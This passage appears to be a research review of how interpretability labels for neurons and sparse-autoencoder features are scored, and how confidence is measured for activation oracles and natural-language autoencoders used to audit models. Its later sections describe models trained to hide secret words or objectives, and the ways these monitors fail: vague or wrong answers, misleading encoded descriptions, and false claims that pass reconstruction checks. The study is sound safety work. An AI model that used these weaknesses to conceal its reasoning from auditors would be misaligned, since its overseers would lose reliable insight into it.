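A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activity, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covers 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

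Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, which makes simulation expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper tests that ask only for yes-or-no answers. Two of them are now common:

- **Detection.** The scoring model reads the label and an excerpt, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt.
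- **Fuzzing.** Some tokens in each excerpt carry marks. In some excerpts these are the tokens on which the feature is active, and in others they are not. The scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

The usual score for fuzzing is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive excerpts. The *eleuther_fuzz* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, describes a test with 100 excerpts of each kind. A scoring model that correctly judges 90 of the active excerpts and 70 of the inactive ones gets 0.80, and guessing gets 0.5.

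In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, a label for feminine pronouns and nouns that indicate a woman scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another label covered proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which is nearly every noun. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing.

### Treating a test score as confidence

A label's score looks like a measure of confidence because each label gets one number, higher is better, and people can use it to decide which labels to keep. Singh (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, describes a method that returns each label with a reliability score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, call the highest-scoring labels the most confident. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across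 Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its labels are faithful. If half the excerpts are inactive, however, an accuracy of 0.75 means the scoring model is wrong about one excerpt in four.

The score comes from an external test on whatever excerpts the test happened to include, and doesn't depend on how sure the labelling model was. It also isn't a probability, so a simulation score of 0.8 doesn't mean the label has an 80% chance of being right. Calibration therefore doesn't apply directly, but discrimination does, because labels with higher scores should be more accurate.

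The labelling model could also state its confidence in each label, but no study appears to have checked whether that confidence predicts the label's accuracy. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposes labels, tests them on the model and revises them. The agent ranks the labels by their test results instead of by stated confidence.

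### Errors in the highest-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 labels from the roughly 1,700 (about the top 0.6%) that had scored at least 0.8 in Bills and colleagues' data. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The label's precision is the share of these on which the neuron was active. The team also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active. The label's recall is the share of these places that it covered.

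On average, the neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that fitted their labels (precision 0.64), and the labels missed half of the places where the neurons were active (recall 0.50). F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

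Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so the score didn't help in choosing between them. But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities hardly varies. A test that included low-scoring labels might have shown a clear link.

Huang and colleagues also counted any activity above zero, whereas a high simulation score is supposed to mean that a label accounts for a neuron's *strongest* activity. Including weak activity probably made recall lower than it would be for strong activity alone. It can't explain the low precision, because even faint activity on "Thursday" would have counted in the label's favour.

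The high scores are possible because the simulation test rarely includes the cases that would expose an error. The score for each neuron came from ten excerpts, five with very strong activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5. The test can reveal the mistake only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $q$ of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

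$$1-(1-q)^5\approx 5q$$

With one such excerpt in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%, so the label will almost certainly escape with a perfect score.

Detection and fuzzing use more inactive excerpts but have a milder version of the same weakness. EleutherAI, the research group that developed these tests, acknowledges that they favour recall and that random counterexamples test precision only weakly. Human checks often have a similar gap. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most examine only whether a label matches the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

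A more demanding test is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as instructions for web development, and the feature stayed completely inactive. A better label was the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia had labelled another feature as third-person singular verbs, but it was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels plausibly described the examples but were far too broad.

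### Scores and human judgement

The best evidence for the scores is that they correlate with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described the feature's activity in particular excerpts, from 1 (unrelated) to 4. The rank correlation with the average rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the scores can usefully separate good labels from bad ones. But the raters seem to have seen mainly excerpts in which the feature was active. If so, they would have missed the same errors of precision that the tests miss.

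The scores do less well when researchers examine individual features more closely. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected three labels for each of 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B and scored each label in three ways. Three interpretability researchers then sorted features by whether the labels were adequate and, if not, what had gone wrong. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also sorted the features using fixed score thresholds.

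One category was for noisy features, which are active on unrelated pieces of text and have no accurate short label. On a reference set of 233 features, the score rule correctly identified only 10% of the noisy ones and classed 58% as well explained. The three researchers' sessions correctly identified 67–87% of the noisy ones. But the rule found 84% of the features that really were well explained, compared with 55–75% for the researchers.

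This probably makes the scores look worse than they are. The rule accepted labels with an average score as low as 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives, and a stricter threshold would have let through fewer noisy features. The reference set also reflects one author's judgement, made with help from a language model. Still, one of the three researchers disregarded the scores, another said they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement as a result.

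The score of a single label can't reveal some problems. One researcher found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The explanations were faithful when judged one feature at a time, and only comparing the two features revealed that the boundary between them was arbitrary.

### Passing the test without reading the label

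A high score is evidence about a label only if the scoring model needed the label to achieve that score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined whether this was the case for 500 features of GPT-2 small, using the results of 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia.

The number of marked tokens gave a clue to whether an excerpt was active. In active excerpts, the test software marked only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activity, an average of 1.9 tokens. In inactive excerpts, it marked the average number of tokens with *any* activity, rounded up. This number was the same for every inactive excerpt in a test and averaged 3.6 across tests. Someone who knew the number for a test could answer "inactive" whenever an excerpt had exactly that many marks and "active" otherwise, without reading the label or the text.

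This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. The comparison is slightly unfair because using the rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive excerpts have. A second rule instead classifies excerpts with the most marks in the test as inactive. Chen chose this rule before testing it on 500 more features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of 27 tests from a Gemma model, the second rule had no clear advantage.

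A simulation can also score well without using the label. Most of Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the active excerpts, activity peaks on the middle token. Predicting activity only on the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activity.

The scoring models didn't necessarily use the shortcut. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks held no clue to the answer, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scoring models, changed by only −0.001, so it evidently didn't depend on counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other scoring model, accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. It may have relied on position, or these excerpts may have been harder.

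Chen also tested whether labels help when the obvious clues are gone. For 49 features, he took longer excerpts from ordinary web text, with the peak activity at a random position. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, predicted the activity from either the real label or one from another feature. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, and the real label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within an excerpt, which is harder than telling active excerpts from inactive ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower, with 0.194 for the real labels and 0.019 for the shuffled ones.

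Labels therefore contain information about when features are active, but a label can beat a shuffled one and still be too broad. For a neuron that is active on mentions of Wednesday but not Thursday, "days of the week" would be a far better predictor than a label about cooking, even though it would wrongly include Thursday.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence only if it is higher than any rule can achieve without the label, and if a shuffled label does not reach the same level. This standard is sensible for new tests but too strict for judging old scores, because a scoring model can genuinely use a label and still score lower than a rule that exploits a flaw in the software. The experiments with rebuilt marks and shuffled labels are more direct evidence of whether the label mattered.

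Chen also does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary text ranked the 49 features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.732. This is weak reassurance, because when Chen planted a positional clue in the data for half of the features, his test for distorted rankings failed to detect it in all 200 trials.

### Whether a feature gets the same score twice

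Even a test without shortcuts is of little use if the result depends on which excerpts it happens to include. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the *reliability* of scores, meaning how well repeated scores for the same feature agree. They used the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

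$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose the features' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, but each feature's score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC is then 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01), or 0.2, so four fifths of the variation in scores is noise. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

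The team aimed for about 250 features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B in each experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the random draw of active examples, the collection of text, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the label. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Each table cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
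| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw of active examples | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.021 / −0.049 |
| Collection of text | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.028 / 0.155 |
| Labelling model | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.568 / 0.435 |
| Wording of the label | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.860 / 0.930 |

Rewording a label barely changed its detection and simulation scores, but drawing new examples from the same text changed them almost completely. (An intraclass correlation, or ICC, slightly below zero is best read as zero.) Van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable test overall and fuzzing unreliable throughout, although fuzzing was the most stable of the three when only the examples changed.

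Low reliability across text collections is harder to interpret, because the label of a feature for computer code may deserve a high score on GitHub and a low one on Wikipedia. Differences between collections can't explain low reliability on new examples from the same collection.

*C²R* (2026) seems more encouraging. It reports that scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, and that GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time. These figures test the judge, but the main source of noise in van der Ben and colleagues' results is the choice of examples. Two judges can agree closely about the same excerpts even if both would give a different score on another set.

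The noise limits how well a score can predict anything else. If the errors are random, a score's correlation with the true accuracy of a label can't exceed the square root of the ICC. For detection, that is 0.42 on Pythia and 0.27 on Apertus. Averaging helps, because $k$ independent draws with reliability $\rho$ have a combined reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75. As with repeated self-explanations, averaging over draws removes only the random error. If every draw lacks the counterexample that would expose a bad label, the average will still be too high.

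Scores may vary less in practice than these figures indicate, because Van der Ben and colleagues appear to have used about ten active examples per feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive ones. But Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 small, which Chen examined, had only 20 active and 5 inactive examples.

Researchers often compare types of sparse autoencoder by their average label scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for every test on both models, the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. On Pythia, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The type mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% of the variation and the collection of text accounted for 50%.

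Average scores may not show this instability. Across four collections of text, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws and found that the overlap for detection and simulation was close to or below chance, which is an average of 0.4 shared features for two random sets of ten out of 250. The overlap among the top twenty was also close to or below chance. Someone who studies the ten "best explained" features may therefore be choosing them almost at random.

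The labels stayed similar across these conditions even when their scores differed, so agreement among repeated labels is not evidence that their scores are reliable.

Noise also makes it easy to mistake luck for improvement. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent revises its first label up to four times, and the label that ranks highest on seven measures wins. A revised label won for 79% of features when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for 64% when it used GPT-4o mini. But if all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would win 80% of the time by chance, so these win rates don't show that revision helps. Individual cases suggest that it can. In one, the first label described knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions added that the text was in informal French. Because a winning score is partly luck, it will tend to fall on a retest.

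### When a feature is active and what it does

A label can predict a feature's activity perfectly without indicating what the feature does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. "Full stops" would be an excellent label in either case, but switching the neuron off would have different effects.

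Huang and colleagues tested whether label scores could identify neurons that affect the model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". They recorded the activity of selected neurons while the model processed another country's name, then inserted that activity while it processed "Canada". If those neurons carry information about location, the model should name the other country's capital. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs and expressions of time.

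In most of these tests, except those involving numbers, choosing neurons by their label scores worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons by their *measured* activity on relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. Measured activity thus helped identify the neurons that affected the output, and the labels probably failed partly because they described that activity badly. The effects came from hundreds of neurons at once, and the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the output.

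Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases, they wrote separate labels for what features do and gave them an intervention score, which measures how much easier the label is to guess from text that the model writes with the feature turned up. Features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average. A low detection or fuzzing score can therefore mean that the labelling model tried to describe what activates the feature when its effect would have been easier to describe.

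The same gap matters for steering, in which researchers turn up a feature to push the model's output towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and compared each autoencoder's average label score, from a test like detection, with how well its features steered the model. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.298, so the autoencoder with the higher label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest for autoencoders with the fewest features active at a time (0.54) and disappeared for those with the most.

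Wang and colleagues then selected the features that changed the model's next-word probabilities most when turned up. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the link between label scores and steering fell to around zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. That may go too far. Judging by their outline of the method, the second comparison used the gain in steering from selection rather than final steering performance. An autoencoder that already steered well would have less to gain, which could hide a link between label scores and final performance. Both comparisons are also between whole autoencoders, so they don't establish whether a high-scoring feature steers better than a low-scoring one from the same autoencoder.

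In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a more general reason to expect a gap. Natural text moves a model's activations only in certain directions, while an intervention can push them in others. Two models could therefore behave identically on all natural text and still respond in opposite ways to the same intervention. Without further assumptions, no statistic from natural text can determine what an intervention will do, however much text is used.

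In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Switching off the feature ranked first by one statistical measure of importance barely changed this probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four models, predictions from natural activity got the direction of such effects right in only 17–35% of cases. In some of the failures, the method may have predicted no effect because it looked only at the last token and the feature was active earlier. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its activations, were right in 91–97% of cases.

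Guo and colleagues did not test label scores, but their argument applies to these scores at least as strongly. The statistics they tested relate a feature's activity to the model's output, whereas simulation, detection and fuzzing scores never involve the output. For example, before switching off a feature labelled "deception", a developer would learn more about the likely effect from the feature's gradient than from a high score on its label.

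## Confidence in descriptions of a model's internal activations

A feature label describes what tends to activate one feature across many texts. An overseer may want to answer a narrower question, such as whether a model is concealing something at a particular point in a conversation. An activation oracle can answer such questions in words, but it doesn't give a confidence score, so researchers have tried several ways to add one.

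### How an activation oracle works

An oracle is usually a copy of the target model, the model under study, with some extra training. The target reads a prompt, and researchers record its activations at one layer for the last few tokens. The oracle gets a different prompt, made up of a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the software adds a rescaled copy of the target's vector $h_k$ to the oracle's own internal state $r_k$:

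$$\tilde r_k=r_k+s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}$$

The strength $s$ is normally 1, which gives the added vector the same length as $r_k$. The added vector keeps only the direction of the target's activation. The oracle then generates its answer as usual, without access to the target's text.

Oracles learn to do this from about a million examples. Some are questions about a hidden system prompt, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and many require the oracle to give the words just before or after the recorded activation. Anthropic warns that an oracle may infer things that the target model has not inferred. For example, the target's activations might represent several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, and the oracle could draw that conclusion itself. At worst, the oracle may only be making a plausible guess.

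Testing whether confidence separates good answers from guesses requires knowing the right answers. Torrielli and colleagues used target models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon" or "blue", without naming it. Because the experimenters know the word, they can mark each answer by string matching, which isn't possible in most tests of explanations.

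The secret word also doesn't appear in the target's input text, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing that text. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

### Five measures of confidence

Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, which read models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target (such as "Hint me") and three wordings of the question gave 6,000 samples for each method. They compared five kinds of confidence:

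- **Written number.** The oracle answers, then replies to a question about how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Answer probability.** The experimenters multiply together the probabilities that the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer word.
- **Agreement.** The oracle answers 20 times with random sampling. The most common word counts as its answer, and that word's share of the 20 is the confidence.
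- **Fixed labels.** The question is again how confident the oracle is, but it must choose from five labels between "very low" and "very high". The experimenters don't let it write a reply. They calculate the probability of each label and use the probability of "very high".
- **Forced choice.** The experimenters calculate the probability $p(w)$ of each of the 20 candidate words as the answer. The most probable word $\hat w$ is the answer, with confidence

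$$c=\frac{p(\hat w)}{\sum_{v} p(v)}$$

where the sum covers all 20 candidates. This is the only method that needs a list of possible answers.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order. The agreement results are for a sampling temperature of 1; temperature controls how much the answers vary.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
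| Written number | 0.41 / 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.75 / 0.40 | 0.22 / 0.78 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.56 / 0.53 |
| Answer probability | 0.41 / 0.26 / 0.84 | 0.23 / 0.13 / 0.84 | 0.22 / 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.43 / 0.15 / 0.91 |
| Agreement | 0.40 / 0.06 / 0.83 | 0.23 / 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 0.13 / 0.89 |
| Fixed labels | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.81 | 0.23 / 0.07 / 0.78 | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.43 / 0.09 / 0.81 |
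| Forced choice | 0.65 / 0.08 / 0.94 | 0.53 / 0.08 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 0.09 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.13 / 0.96 |

The confidence number an oracle writes is almost useless for predicting whether its answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" essentially every time, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote slightly higher numbers when it was wrong. Because the numbers are nearly always close to 100, the ECE is almost the same as the error rate. In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle wrote 100% for both the right answer and the wrong one, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

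Forced choice ranks first and the written number last on all four oracles, but the order of the three methods between them varies. Answer probability has a higher AUROC than agreement on two oracles and a lower one on the other two. Torrielli and colleagues nevertheless say that the methods rank in the same order on every oracle.

### Why fixed labels reveal more than a written number

The written number and the fixed labels come from the same question, but the AUROC for the labels is higher on every oracle. Using labels instead of numbers doesn't explain the difference, because "very high" was the most probable label on nearly every sample. An oracle that wrote out its most probable label would have been as uninformative as one that wrote a number.

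The information is in how the oracle distributes probability over the confidence labels. Suppose it gives "very high" a probability of 0.95 after one answer and 0.60 after another. It would normally write "very high" both times, so only the probabilities would show the difference. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the oracle has kept chat models' tendency to express high confidence whatever the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* found a similar mismatch between internal signal and written confidence in ordinary answers.

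For the two larger oracles, the probability of "very high" was the best-calibrated confidence measure, but for Qwen3-8B its expected calibration error was 0.43. Someone without labelled examples would not know whether it was well calibrated for their oracle.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found the same effect in yes-or-no answers. They asked an oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic. Oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question, and this one was right only half the time. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic reasoning with an AUROC of 0.83.

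### How generic words crowd out the answer

Forced choice raised accuracy on all four oracles and more than doubled it on two. When an oracle writes freely, it divides its probability among all possible words. Suppose it gives "secret" 30%, "password" 20%, "blue" 12% and the other 19 candidates 8% between them. It is most likely to write "secret", a word from the question. Under forced choice only the candidates count, so "blue" has 12 of their combined 20 points, or 60%.

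The oracles' mistakes fit this account. In free text, 98–100% of wrong answers named none of the 20 candidates, and instead gave words such as "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all. On those samples, forced choice found the right word 32–48% of the time. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers named the secret word, forced choice found it in 23–30% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The oracles therefore had information about the word that did not appear in their written answers.

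These mistakes also make the AUROC figures hard to compare. Almost all the wrong free-text answers are off the candidate list, so someone with the list could reject every answer that isn't on it. This rule would have an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher, better than forced choice. The main benefit of forced choice is that it finds more right answers. Its AUROC is still impressive because every one of its mistakes is a plausible word.

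The test of agreement was easier than its AUROC suggests. Much of the task was separating words like "moon" from words like "secret", which a person reading the answers could do unaided. An auditor needs help with false answers that look reasonable, and few of the free-text answers on this task were identifiably of that kind.

### Audits without a list or an answer key

An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't have a list of answers that includes the right one, or examples of other models with known objectives of the same kind. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one for auditing. They recommend measuring confidence by the agreement among answers sampled at a temperature of 1. They also note that ranking the answers well matters more here than calibration, because the auditor will check the most confident ones by hand.

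Some audit questions come with a short list of possible answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The experimenters compare the scores of the two words and ask the question with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. In the secret-word test, the list always included the right answer. If an auditor's list left out the true objective, forced choice would still pick one of the wrong answers, and the confidences would still add up to 1. Torrielli and colleagues did not test how confident an oracle would be in that situation.

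Without a list, the meaning of an agreement figure, such as 19 of 20 samples agreeing, depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose. At 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle repeated itself so often that its ECE was 0.61. At 1.75, the ECE was 0.04, although accuracy was nearly the same. The AUROC changed far less, from 0.62 to 0.74. The best temperature ranged from 1 to 2 across the four oracles. Finding it requires labelled examples, although five secret words were enough to get close.

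Labelled examples may also be less useful than they appear, because an auditor always faces a new secret. When half of the Qwen3-8B samples served as labelled data, rescaling the answer probability cut its ECE on the other half from 0.26 to about 0.02. When the labelled data instead came from ten of the secret words, rescaling cut the ECE on the other ten words only from 0.17 to 0.13. Three of the four rescaling methods made the calibration of agreement slightly worse on new words.

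The results also pool 20 secret words that differ greatly in difficulty. The Qwen3-8B oracle identified "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle never identified "wave" or "song". Torrielli and colleagues resampled whole words and found that forced choice still ranked highest and the written number lowest, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few words. But they don't report AUROC for each word, and an auditor usually has only one suspect model. If that model's secret were "wave", all 300 of the Gemma-2-9B oracle's answers would be wrong, and no confidence threshold could find a correct one.

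Counting agreement is simple when the answer is one word, but for a sentence such as "the model is hiding its real reason for refusing", someone has to decide which other sentences make the same claim, and the confidence will depend on how strictly they judge. All four oracles also share one training recipe, so oracles trained in other ways could behave differently. However, the four differ considerably in accuracy and in which layers they read best, which makes the ranking of the methods more convincing.

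### Vague answers and repeated mistakes

The secret-word test counts generic answers as wrong, but in open-ended use they often can't be wrong. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested released oracles on problems closer to real audits. In the forum version of the study, a judge model classed 49.4% of 77 answers about a model's reasoning as vague or generic. Specific answers were often wrong. For example, one oracle referred to the letters in BANANA when the problem was about arranging plates in a circle.

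Agreement between samples is a less useful measure of confidence when the answers are vague. If an oracle answers every mathematics problem by saying that the model is working through a calculation, all 20 samples will match and none will be false. An auditor who selected answers for high agreement would then get the least informative ones.

An oracle's answers can also agree because it repeats the same mistake. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model arithmetic problems and used the oracle to read the answer from the activations before the model wrote it. The oracle output "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They did not measure agreement, but the answers of such an oracle could agree very often and still be wrong. Repeated self-explanations have the same weakness, since sampling again removes only the errors that vary.

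An oracle can also reach a correct answer without reading the model's internal state as intended. Most of its training consists of predicting nearby words, so it may recover the text around an activation and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. To rule this out, they found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred both when the model had all the information it needed and when some was missing. The oracle gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 pairs and never correctly identified what was missing. The activations on those few words may not have contained the difference, so perhaps no oracle could have found it. Even then, a confident answer would have been no more useful to the auditor.

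An oracle can answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes disclosed more without activations than with them. They recommend also running every test without activations. This would help when confidence is measured by agreement among repeated answers. If 18 of 20 answers agree when the oracle has the activations, and 17 of 20 give the same answer without them, the agreement has little to do with the target model.

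Tests in narrower settings did find some signal. On 15 multiple-choice questions, the oracle chose the right reason for a change in the model's reasoning 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the nearby words, a difference of about three questions. The forced-choice results are much stronger evidence that a list of options brings out information that free-text answers miss.

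Bauer and colleagues report the most encouraging result for agreement between samples. On the secret-word task, their oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten samples per question and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed, 19.4% of the questions remained, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right answers before filtering. The filter works very well here, but this is again a task where the answer is a single word and a generic answer counts as a mistake.

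They also retrained oracles to be less vague, using questions about what a model would go on to write. The answers became more specific, and a judge at first found more invented details in them, because false claims are easier to detect when they are specific. Further changes to the training reduced the number of invented details. An oracle may therefore appear to make few mistakes only because its answers are vague.

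### Reconstruction as a score

Natural language autoencoders seem to offer what the auditor lacks, a score for any description without a list or an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the other sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. If $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ the average one, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

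$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A text that allows such good reconstruction must contain a lot of information about the activation, but its claims may still be false.

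Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are clear that this doesn't follow, because nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns the point into a proof. Let $\sigma$ be a consistent change of wording, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. If $R$ is the original reconstructor, define a new one that undoes the swap before it starts:

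$$R'(z)=R\bigl(\sigma^{-1}(z)\bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R'\bigl(\sigma(z)\bigr)=R(z)$$

Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but anyone who takes the new text at face value will believe that the model is thinking about mice. Even the highest reconstruction score therefore can't rule out a misleading description.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such private codes in all five standard training runs on small synthetic worlds where the truth was known exactly. They seem less important in the Claude autoencoders, because when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

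A more common failure is a description that gets the theme right and the details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and treat individual claims with suspicion. They also tested whether they could use reconstruction to identify false claims. On average, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to be much use for judging any single claim.

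Dingeto's audit of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B suggests why. The autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the replacements noticeably lowered the score. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test also missed much of the information known to be present. Even so, one could evidently replace most of a description's details with false ones without visibly lowering its score.

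Denamganaï cites a starker case. Researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, starting from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it read a text. They trained another starting from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the two explained nearly the same share of the variance, 70% and 68%, but a judge found 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. Training also lowered the normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims, which was 21% at the start.

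*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) followed three models through training. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the passage, but an index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, with a correlation with reconstruction between 0.78 and 0.96. In descriptions from four autoencoders released by Anthropic, the passage contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims, yet a reader could use the descriptions to pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

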